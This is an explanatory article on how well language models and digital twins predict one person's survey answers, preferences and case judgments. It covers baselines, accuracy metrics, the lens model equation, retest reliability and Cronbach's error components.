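# How Accurately AI Systems Predict an Individual Person's Judgments

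## What it means to predict one person's judgment

Predicting a person's judgment means estimating how that person would answer a question, or what they would choose or prefer, before seeing their response. Friends and spouses do this daily, and statisticians do it from survey records. Since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly used language models to do it. A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces likely continuations of the text it receives. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

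Denise Harlow, an invented example, is 61, lives in Ohio, has no education beyond high school, is self-employed and votes Republican. A survey asks her how far she agrees, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), that the government should do more to narrow the gap between rich and poor. A researcher writes a prompt with the details above, the question and the scale, and asks a model to predict her answer as one number. The model outputs 2, but Denise answers 4. The prompt didn't mention that she spent two years in her forties without health insurance, which changed how she thinks about the subject.

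Denise is the target person here, and the question is an item. Each fact in the prompt is a cue, which is observable information about her that a predictor can use. The task resembles filling an empty cell in a table that has a row for every person and a column for every item. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) defines one version of the task as predicting a respondent's answer to one question from their answers to all the others.

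Real prompts look much like the one for Denise. A prompt printed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a profile, a country and a year, and ends: "Predict the most likely answer for this respondent." Other researchers tell the model to speak as the person. The choice of wording may matter little. Wang (2026) tried both wordings on a small model in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* and found no detectable difference in how well the output tracked individuals.

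### Three kinds of target

Denise's 4 is an opinion expressed as a survey answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues predicted answers of this kind to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard source on American attitudes. A predictor can make mistakes when converting an opinion to a number on a scale. Wang found that a model put countries in the wrong order on 11 of 42 items, and in nearly all of these the numbers ran opposite to the direction of the question. Labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem.

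Preferences are choices between options, such as which of two apartments Denise would rent or which of two chatbot replies she would rather read. Chatbot replies have attracted a good deal of work because developers train their systems with reward models, programs that score a reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. Tastes in replies overlap heavily. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs of replies in which one satisfies a particular user's wants and the other neglects them. The best model picked the right reply in up to 75.94% of pairs, where a coin toss would manage 50%, and it did so from the user's question alone, with no profile of the user. (A language model wrote the replies to fit or violate each user's criteria, so these are not choices that the users made themselves.)

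*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a reward model fitted to real choices by 200 people, with a median of 225 choices each. The model had one part shared by everyone and a separate adjustment for each person. Removing the adjustments changed accuracy on new choices by 0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method can detect simple differences in taste. On artificial users with opposed tastes, a user's own component predicted choices correctly 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared component. Real people may still differ in ways that this kind of adjustment cannot express.

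Judgments of cases are about something outside the target person, such as whether an act is wrong, whether a comment is offensive, or who should receive a donated kidney. One pair of candidates in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is a 55-year-old and a 32-year-old who both have no dependents and have two alcoholic drinks a day. For offensive comments, the judges are usually annotators, who label text that engineers use to train software. Engineers used to settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a move towards modeling each annotator separately, partly because a majority label can hide a minority's view.

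Some annotators are much easier to predict than others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings and found larger errors for annotators whose ratings more often differed from other people's. If a person holds ordinary views, a predictor can do well by predicting what most people would say.

### Four kinds of predictor

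For that reason, any claim to have predicted Denise's answers needs a comparison with a predictor that uses no information about her. If Americans average 3.2 on the income question, the item-mean baseline predicts 3.2 for Denise and for everyone else. Similar baselines always predict the most common answer, or put the question to a language model with an empty profile. The average and the most common answer require existing survey answers to the question, whereas a language model can guess the answer to a question nobody has ever asked.

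A demographic prompt, like the one about Denise, describes the person only by attributes such as age, sex, race, education and party. The model would have made the same prediction for anyone else in Ohio with the same attributes, apart from random variation in its output.

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed data about one real person and told to answer as that person. Park and colleagues used an automated voice interviewer to talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes how the full transcript then goes into the model's prompt. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead built its twins from each person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning,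 money and other topics, roughly 128,000 characters in all.

A trained predictor learns from other people's answers to the same items it must predict. It can be a conventional statistical model, which might learn that people who distrust banks tend to favor redistribution, or a language model that has been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a narrower set of examples to adjust its internal parameters. Either way, a sample of people must answer an item before the model can predict it, so a trained predictor can't be used for an entirely new question.

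In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues tested all four approaches on the same survey questions. Choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and a demographic prompt was right 60.4% of the time, about one percentage point more. A twin with both interview and survey data reached 72.8%, and a fine-tuned model with the same data reached 75.2%. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

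### How to score a prediction

All these percentages depend on held-out answers, which the target person has given but the researchers keep out of the predictor's input and use only for scoring. Keeping them out takes care because people repeat themselves. Park and colleagues dropped survey questions that overlapped in substance with the interview, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one scored question in ten.

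Exact-match accuracy is the share of predictions that equal the person's answer. If 6 of 10 predictions for Denise match her answers, accuracy is 60%. The measure counts all wrong predictions equally, however far off they are, so it suits a choice between two apartments better than a rating on a five-point scale.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer, ignoring direction. Misses of 0, 1 and 2 points give a mean absolute error of 1. Many researchers turn the distance into an accuracy score by dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1:

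accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) give the example of a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The prediction is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. Under the same formula, the prediction of 2 for Denise's answer of 4 scores 0.5, whereas exact-match accuracy counts it as wrong. Two studies that both report "75% accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

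Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If three people answer 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although no prediction matches and the mean absolute error is 2. Such a predictor would be useless for predicting Denise's exact answer but excellent for predicting whether she favors redistribution more than her neighbor does. The item-mean baseline, by contrast, can have small errors but cannot rank two people, because it gives both the same number.

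### A population's average and one of its members

The first researchers to simulate people with language models studied populations. They built sets of simulated respondents, called "silicon samples", and compared their overall results with those of real surveys. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that this early work did not assess whether each simulated person matched a real one. The omission is easy to overlook because accurate overall results seem to imply that each person was simulated accurately.

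Accurate predictions about a group do not imply accurate predictions about each person in it. If 50 people answer 2 on the income question and 50 answer 4, a predictor that outputs 3 for everybody gets the average exactly right and every person wrong. Guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low in an average, but this can't happen with a prediction about one person. Matching the full spread of answers isn't enough either. If a predictor assigned the 100 true answers to people at random, the average and the spread would both be perfect, but the predictions would carry no information about anyone.

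Wang measured both kinds of success, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the prompt gave only sex and age, simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real individuals never exceeded 0.028 in the main experiment, while an ordinary regression on five demographic facts, fitted to the real answers, reached 0.210. The two language models tested were small open ones, far weaker than the best of 2026, so the near-zero result is weak evidence of how a stronger model would score.

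The gap also appears with larger commercial models. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to build 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real European. The outputs correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for a person of that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because real people's answers correlated just 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile. A predictor that always gave the typical answer would therefore get no higher than 0.44 with individuals, and both models fell well short of that.

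AI systems can predict survey totals well without simulating individual people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked models directly what share of a population would tick each option in a survey, and compared the answers with results from panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. The direct answers differed from the published shares by 6.27 percentage points on average, compared with 12.39 for the panels, and were closer in all nine comparisons. Doudkin works for an AI company, Minds AI Labs, but the result is unfavorable to simulated panels. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published group-level answer distributions, with no individual records. On surveys from families it had seen in training, the model predicted the direction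 of group differences correctly 84% of the time. A pollster could use such a model, but it could not predict how one member of a group differs from the rest.

Predicting individuals accurately also doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the group. Predictions can be close to each person's answer but vary too little, which understates how much people disagree. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) includes a case in which a fuller profile brought the predicted distribution closer to the truth while individual accuracy fell. A simulated population can also match the real answers to each question separately while its members hold combinations of views that no human respondent holds. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this failure and found that all six language models in their main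 test left some real respondents without a close simulated counterpart.

### Who wants such predictions

How accurate predictions about individuals need to be depends on their use. Survey and market researchers want to try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork, or to gauge the views of groups that are hard to recruit. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Simile, a company that sells panels of synthetic respondents, raised $100 million from investors in February 2026. These researchers can tolerate large errors about individuals, provided the errors do not all lean the same way. Suchecki and Florès judge their own results good enough for pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment.

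Makers of personal assistants have a harder problem, because each assistant serves one user, who gains nothing when errors cancel out across a million others. Peng and colleagues mention software that might negotiate, work or even date on a person's behalf. How accurate such software needs to be depends on what happens after a mistake. An assistant that fills a grocery basket can be wrong fairly often if Denise checks the basket before paying, but one that turns down a job offer in her name cannot. Both also have to beat the default of doing what most people would want, which the reward-model results suggest is hard.

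The most demanding use is deciding for someone who cannot decide, as when a family must say whether an unconscious patient would want a risky operation. The family decides once, and the patient cannot correct a choice that may be irreversible. If a predictor is right for 75% of patients, the family cannot tell whether their relative is among the other 25% unless it also gives a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right in this case. Without the predictor, the family would rely on its own guess, so a useful predictor has to be more accurate than the people who know the patient best, rather than meet a fixed percentage.

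## The lens model: how cues connect a person to a prediction

A predictor cannot see Denise's answer to the income question and has to infer it from facts that are only loosely related to it. Psychologists have studied such judgments with the lens model since the 1950s. Egon Brunswik developed the model to describe how people judge an object's size or distance from imperfect signals, and his student Kenneth Hammond extended it to judgments about people. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. In a diagram of the model, lines spread out from an object to a row of cues and then meet at a person's judgment of that object, much as a lens gathers light.

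A 1954 study by Hammond's student Todd illustrates the parts of the model. Todd asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. The criterion is the true value the judge is trying to estimate, here the patient's score on a standard IQ test. The cues were scores summarizing the inkblot responses, and the judgment was the psychologist's estimate. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion, so a score that tends to be high in patients with high IQs has high validity. Cue utilization is how strongly a cue affects the judgment, whether or not it should. Achievement is the correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the IQ scores across all 78 patients, and the median among the psychologists was 0.47.

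Whether 0.47 is a good result depends on the cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that the best weighted sum of the four most valid cues correlated only 0.479 with IQ. Weighting those cues better would therefore have helped the typical psychologist very little, although some psychologists relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. When the psychologists could also read what the patients had said, their median rose to 0.64.

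### Denise as judge and as target

The lens model applies twice when an AI system predicts a person's judgment, because the person and the system are both judges. Suppose Denise rates how strong a claim each patient on a waiting list has to a donated kidney. Her cues are the patients' ages, dependents and drinking habits, and her judgment is the rating. Her lens has no criterion, because the true strength of a patient's claim can't be measured. The AI system's criterion is Denise's rating, and its cues are the patient's features and whatever it knows about Denise.

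The AI's achievement can measure how well it predicts differences between people or differences between cases. When it predicts a thousand respondents' answers to the income question, the cues are facts about the respondents, such as party and education, and a cue is valid if it tracks their answers. When it predicts Denise's judgments of forty kidney patients, the cues are features of the patients, and a feature is valid to the extent that it affects her judgments. Her cue utilization is then the predictor's cue validity. To learn her weights directly, a predictor needs many of her judgments on similar cases, so a single answer to a survey question isn't enough.

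Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to estimate how much weight a person gives each feature of a case. A researcher shows one person many cases, records a judgment on each, and fits a regression that predicts the judgments from the features. The coefficients are the estimated weights. Dhami and Mumpower describe a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 invented cases. The cases varied on nine features, such as the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were duplicates, which showed how often a judge decided the same case differently the second time, and the researchers kept another seven to test the fitted models.

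A captured policy usually has few features, about three on average, and can predict a person's judgments well. Hammond fitted a model to each psychologist's IQ estimates for half of Todd's patients and tested it on the other half, where the median correlation between the model's predictions and the psychologist's estimates was 0.85. The models predicted the psychologists' estimates much more accurately than the psychologists had predicted the patients' IQs.

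In 1966 Hammond, Wilkins and Todd had people make this kind of prediction in a procedure they called interpersonal learning. Dhami and Olsson (2008) explain in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* that the participant sees the same cues as another person and predicts that person's response rather than the state of the world. The other person's response is the criterion, so the match between prediction and response measures how well the participant knows that person's way of judging. An AI system that predicts Denise's kidney ratings has the same task.

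How people learn about another person affects how well they predict that person's judgments. In *Judgment policy and interpersonal learning*, Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher (1970) had 96 people predict a target person's judgments about the growth of poor countries, and revealed the actual judgment after each prediction. Over 150 trials, participants who started with a regression analysis of the target's judgment policy learned to predict with substantial accuracy. Those who started with the target's own account of the policy, in words or in numbers, did significantly worse.

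Todd's psychologists could not state their own weights accurately either. In later experiments that Dhami and Mumpower describe, participants were quite successful at recognizing their own policy among several others, so people may know more about their policies than they can say. A summary fitted to Denise's past ratings may still be more useful to an AI system than her explanation of them.

### The lens model equation

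A low correlation doesn't reveal why a judge went wrong. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues published an equation that separates the possible reasons, and Tucker simplified it in the same year. It starts with two regressions on the same cues:

criterion = weighted sum of the cues + remainder

judgment = another weighted sum of the cues + another remainder

A regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues, so neither weighted sum can correlate with either remainder. The judgment can therefore move with the criterion only because the two weighted sums move together or because the two remainders do. Adding these contributions gives the lens model equation:

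r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between judgment and criterion.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the criterion and its best weighted sum of the cues. It is low if the facts in a prompt have little to do with people's answers.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and their own best weighted sum. It falls if the judge treats identical cases differently, or follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express.
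- G is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge relies on the cues that matter and reads them in the right direction.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge makes good use of information that the researcher left out, or of a pattern that isn't a weighted sum.

The square root makes C contribute less when the weighted sums explain most of the variation. If C is zero, achievement cannot exceed the smaller of R_e and R_s.

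Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. Putting them into the equation gives:

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

They report a mean achievement of 0.55. This differs slightly from the product of the averages because averaging products generally gives a different result from multiplying averages. For instance, judges with better matching also tended to be more consistent, which raises the average of the product. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has a slightly different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers, for which Dhami and Mumpower give a mean achievement of 0.56.

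Individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with consistency (0.52) or predictability (0.40). Matching was lower in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88), so human judges with more information did not necessarily use it well.

The equation can help diagnose why predictions of survey answers are weak. In Wang's European results, the demographic regression scored 0.210 and the language models scored at most 0.028. If R_e is 0.210 and C is zero, then G × R_s was at most about 0.13. This estimate is rough because both figures are typical values over many countries and questions. It suggests that weak cues were only part of the problem, and that the language models also missed most of the small signal the cues contained.

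When the criterion is a person's judgment, that person's inconsistency also limits the result. Dhami and Olsson give a version of the equation for two judges:

agreement = G·R_1·R_2 + C·√((1 − R_1²)(1 − R_2²))

Let R_1 be Denise's consistency in rating kidney patients, say 0.80, and R_2 the AI's. If the AI has learned her weights perfectly and applies them with complete consistency, then G = 1 and R_2 = 1, and its agreement with her is 0.80. A person with the same policy and consistency as Denise would agree with her at only 0.64, provided their lapses are unrelated. Hammond's school calls this false disagreement, because the two people's ratings differ even though their policies are the same. Retest agreement, meaning how closely people reproduce their own earlier answers, directly measures the inconsistency a predictor faces.

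### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Inconsistency also explains why a simple model of a judge often predicts more accurately than the judge. Suppose a bank fits a regression to a loan officer's past forecasts and then uses it in the officer's place, which psychologists call bootstrapping. The regression keeps the officer's weights, good or bad, but applies them the same way every time, so R_s becomes 1 and achievement becomes G × R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, this product averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The models gained more from consistency than they lost by dropping C. The 0.64 was calculated from past data, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only tests on new cases can properly establish how valid such models are.

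Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a smaller advantage. They excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people seldom get feedback in real life. Across 52 tasks, the models' achievement was on average 0.07 higher than the judges', and the models did better in 42 tasks. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was also 0.03 when the criterion was itself a person's subjective judgment, though only four tasks were of this type.

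These estimates may be too low. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) corrected the components of the equation for measurement error and similar flaws, which increased the models' advantage. Kaufmann and Wittmann later put the corrected figure at 0.23, using a smaller set of studies.

One study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection used a task close to predicting opinions. Eight students estimated other students' scores on an attitude scale. Models of the eight students outperformed the students themselves by 0.73 when the estimates were based on interviews and by 0.67 when they were based on written profiles. No other task produced gaps that large. The size of the advantage is doubtful, because the study had only eight judges and an earlier review gave a figure of 0.08 for it.

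Bootstrapping applies more narrowly when the aim is to predict Denise's own ratings. A model of Denise might forecast which patients will survive a transplant better than she does, because it removes her wavering. But her wavering is part of her ratings, so a model that predicts them can't remove it. Averaging several of an AI's outputs for the same prompt should still work much like bootstrapping, because it reduces the AI's own random variation without changing the weights it gives the cues.

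### Four places where a prediction can fail

Regression weights can't show whether a judge overlooked a cue or noticed it and gave it no weight. In 1995 the personality psychologist David Funder proposed a model that separates these failures. In his model, an accurate personality judgment requires four steps. The person being judged must do something relevant to the trait (relevance), and the judge must be in a position to observe it (availability). The judge must then notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilization).

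Funder was writing about traits, but his stages also apply to opinions. If Denise's two years without health insurance had not changed her views, the episode would be irrelevant, and knowing about it would not help predict them. It did change them, but the prompt left it out, so the wrong prediction of 2 was an error of availability. If a researcher adds a two-hour interview in which Denise mentions the episode once, two errors are still possible, and a longer interview would not fix either. The language model may miss the episode in the transcript, which is an error of detection, or it may notice the episode but still answer 2 because it gives more weight to her party, which is an error of utilization.

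A researcher can distinguish detection from utilization by asking the language model about a cue and then, separately, changing the cue to see whether the model's answer changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, did this with 13 language models and 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources contradict each other, and one has been more accurate in the past. The researchers asked the model which source had been more reliable and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the two sources' records of accuracy.

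Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap completely reversed its choices. Giving two of the less responsive systems an explicit principle for weighing sources made them more sensitive to the records, by 39 and 47 percentage points. The scenarios concern evidence about facts, and the contested choices have no single correct answer. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a language model will use a fact about Denise just because it can repeat it.

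### Language models in the lens

Psychologists have to infer from behavior what a human judge registered, but researchers can record every internal state of an open language model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this access to split the model's side into two successive lenses. In the encoding lens, cues in the text shape the model's internal state, and in the readout lens, that state produces an answer. Laubrock measured encoding with probes, simple classifiers trained to recover the truth from the internal state. If a probe recovers the truth but the model answers incorrectly, the error is in the readout.

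Laubrock tested six open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. One task was to tell human from AI writing in German. The probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average.

Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several raw models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. The results were less conclusive when models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In a further experiment, training on 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed answers about chat messages.

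Laubrock's tests concern who wrote a text and whether a statement is true, not personal preferences, so they give no reason to think that a language model has an accurate picture of Denise that it fails to express. But given these tests, a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the relevant information never reached the model's internal state.

A researcher can fit a regression to a language model's decisions just as to a judge's, because policy capturing needs no access to internal states. Weller and Barkett (2026) did this in *Whose Alignment?*, with organizations as the target. They had ten language models decide 1,000 fair-trial cases that the European Court of Human Rights had already decided, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. They fitted the same kind of regression to the court's decisions and to each model's, and compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional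 weights, 0 for unrelated weights and negative for opposed weights.

The similarity between a system's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither a system's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted it. Systems with weights more similar to the court's also matched more of its decisions, with a correlation of 0.85. Adding a description of the court's weights to the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91. As in the experiment by Summers and colleagues, a summary fitted to past decisions was a useful guide to new ones.

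The same method failed on consumer credit. Before any guidance, five language models' similarity to a lender's past decisions ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and describing the lender's weights to them never raised it above 0.21. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the unguided models matched the lender 44% to 54% of the time, while a regression matched 71.5% of the time. Another regression could predict each model's decisions very well from the applicants' details, so in the lens model equation, consistency was high and matching was close to zero. Averaging repeated answers would have done little to help because the models were already consistent.

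Some of that mismatch may be welcome, because the language models relied less than the lender did on applicants' sex and on whether they were foreign workers. The more serious difficulty in predicting individuals is the amount of data, since a few dozen decisions reveal a person's policy far less clearly than 1,000 recorded decisions reveal a court's.

### Limits of the framework

All of these analyses rely on weighted sums, but people don't always judge that way. Denise might rate every heavy drinker at the bottom, whatever else is true of them, and a weighted sum can only approximate that rule. Dhami and Mumpower point to studies that captured people's policies with simple rules instead, some using only a single cue. Hammond came to regret overemphasizing regression. A regression may be a good tool for predicting Denise's judgments without resembling how she thinks.

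Weights are hard to interpret when cues are correlated. If older patients tend to have fewer dependents, one regression of Denise's ratings may put more weight on age and another more on dependents, though both make nearly the same predictions. Matching can therefore be high even when two sets of weights look different, and a direct comparison of weights, such as Weller and Barkett's, can understate how often two judges would agree. Brunswik thought that people also substitute one cue for another as circumstances change. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a single set of weights per person cannot capture this.

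Every term in the equation also depends on which cases the researcher chose. Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample cases as carefully as they sample people, so that the cues vary and correlate as they do outside the laboratory. Few have done so. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory tasks had no correlation among the cues, while every field task had some. Hammond admitted that he had strayed from the principle too, because he thought keeping to it would leave him "isolated and ostracized."

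The choice of cases matters just as much in a test of an AI system. If a developer invents kidney patients by combining ages, dependents and drinking habits at random, the system's achievement on Denise's ratings may not carry over to a real waiting list. A test made up of extreme cases would overstate the system's accuracy, and one made up of close calls would make the same system look poor.

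## How accuracy is scored, and how a high score can mislead

Even on a well-chosen set of cases, an accuracy of 73% means little without a standard of comparison. Many researchers use retest agreement, which is how closely a person's answers match when they are asked the same questions again. If Denise answers the income question with a 4 in March and a 3 in April, no single prediction can match both answers. If predictions are scored against only her March answer, her inconsistency will sometimes be counted as the predictor's error.

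*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public data set that includes such repeated answers. The researchers surveyed 2,058 American adults four times in early 2025. The fourth survey repeated 88 questions from the first three, including 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a stated price. The researchers scored yes-or-no questions by exact match and most others by the distance between the two answers, relative to the range of the scale. They averaged the scores within each of 17 tasks and then across tasks. By this measure, people reproduced their own answers with 81.72% accuracy.

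### Why people contradict themselves

People may answer the same question differently on a retest because they stop paying attention, misread it or are in a different mood, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They may also have changed their minds. A retest can't separate a real change of mind from a slip, because both make the two answers differ. It also can't reveal persistent habits. If Denise avoids the ends of every scale both times, that habit will count as a stable part of her answers.

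Random variation weakens every correlation with the answers. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error. Researchers estimate it by correlating two rounds of answers from the same people. Suppose a predictor correlates 0.60 with people's settled opinions, and their answers have a reliability of 0.64. If the predictor always gives the same output for the same person, its reliability is 1, and its correlation with the answers is 0.60 × √0.64 = 0.48. A perfect predictor would reach 0.80, which is higher than the retest correlation of 0.64 because a retest compares two sets of answers that both contain random error.

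Liu and colleagues saw the same weakening in real data. They gave language models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality items and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires for each person. Correlations between the questionnaires were stronger in the models' answers than in the people's. When the researchers added random noise to one set of predictions, its correlations fell from 1.55 times the human correlations to 1.12 times. Among the 309 participants who had not rushed through the survey, the correlations in people's own answers were about 8% stronger than in the full sample.

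### Dividing by retest agreement

Normalized accuracy is a predictor's accuracy divided by retest agreement. Toubia and colleagues built digital twins by giving GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to the other questions. The twins were 71.72% accurate, and the researchers report a normalized accuracy of 87.67%. The widely quoted 85% from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study is also a normalized accuracy. Park and colleagues' 2026 figures are 72.8% for the best twin and 79.5% for the retest, which give a normalized accuracy of about 92%.

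Random guessing scores above zero, so such a ratio is not the share of a person's answers that a model can predict. On Toubia and colleagues' questions, random guessing was 59.17% accurate, which is already 72% of retest accuracy. It scored this high partly because answers are scored by distance, so near misses earn partial credit. If someone chooses the midpoint of a five-point scale, a random guess misses by 1.2 points on average and so scores 70%. The twins covered 12.55 of the 22.55 percentage points between random guessing and retest accuracy, or 56%.

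Accuracy can also exceed retest agreement. Suppose Denise says yes to a purchase on a random 70% of occasions. Two of her answers will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a predictor that always says yes will be right 70% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 1.21 (0.70 / 0.58). The predictor can match her answer more often than she does because its guess stays the same, while her repeated answer adds a second source of random variation.

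### Giving everyone the same answers

A predictor can score well without distinguishing between people at all. Suppose Denise and two neighbors, Walt and Rosa, rate their support for three city plans from 0 to 100:

| | Repair roads | Build a stadium | Raise parking fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Walt | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Rosa | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Item mean | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The item-mean baseline predicts 70, 50 and 30 for all three people. It is off by 10, 0 and 10 points for both Denise and Walt, and exactly right for Rosa. The errors add up to 40 points over nine answers, so the mean absolute error is about 4.4 points and the accuracy is 95.6%.

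The predictions also correlate perfectly with each person's profile, meaning that person's answers to the three items. Denise's answers are 30 points above her average, equal to it, and 30 points below it, while the predictions are 20 points above their own average, equal to it, and 20 points below it. This difference in size doesn't affect the correlation, which is 1 for Denise, Walt and Rosa.

But these predictions don't show which of the three people cares most about the roads (Denise) or minds the parking fees least (Walt). Each item has the same prediction for all three people, so the within-item correlation is undefined, and in practice it counts as zero.

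A predictor that always gives the person's true answer plus 10 has a mean absolute error of 10 points and an accuracy of 90%, so it does worse than the baseline on both measures. But its within-item correlation is 1 for both roads and parking fees, and anyone who noticed the constant error could subtract 10 from each prediction to get every answer exactly right.

A fair baseline must leave out the target person's own answer. For Denise, this means using the averages of Walt's and Rosa's answers, which are 65, 50 and 35 and miss hers by 15, 0 and 15 points. Doing the same for all three people raises the mean error from 4.4 points to 6.7. With a thousand respondents, the difference almost disappears.

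### Cronbach's four components

Psychologists met this problem long before there were language models. In the early 1950s they often measured social insight by asking a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would and counting the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a well-known article of 1955, showed that such a count mixes several abilities. Each error, meaning the prediction minus the answer, is the sum of four parts:

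- Elevation is the average of all the judge's predictions minus the average of all the answers. It is large if the judge uses a different part of the scale from everyone else.
- Differential elevation is the error in predicting whether this person gives higher or lower answers than other people in general.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error in predicting whether this item gets higher or lower answers than other items.
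- Differential accuracy is the remaining error. It is small if the judge knows which items this person answers unusually high or low, allowing for the person's general level and the item's average.

Despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, all four measure error, so a low value is good. If every person answers every item, the squares of the four parts, averaged over people and items, add up to the mean squared error. For the three neighbors, they come out like this:

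| Component (mean squared error) | Item mean for everyone | True answer plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 100 |
| Differential elevation | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 44.4 | 0 |
| Total | 44.4 | 100 |

Cronbach used "stereotype accuracy" to mean the ability to predict the norm, which is the average answer of all the people in the study. The name is confusing because the measure has nothing to do with beliefs about groups such as women or Republicans. A judge can have excellent stereotype accuracy without using anyone's group membership, as the item-mean baseline does.

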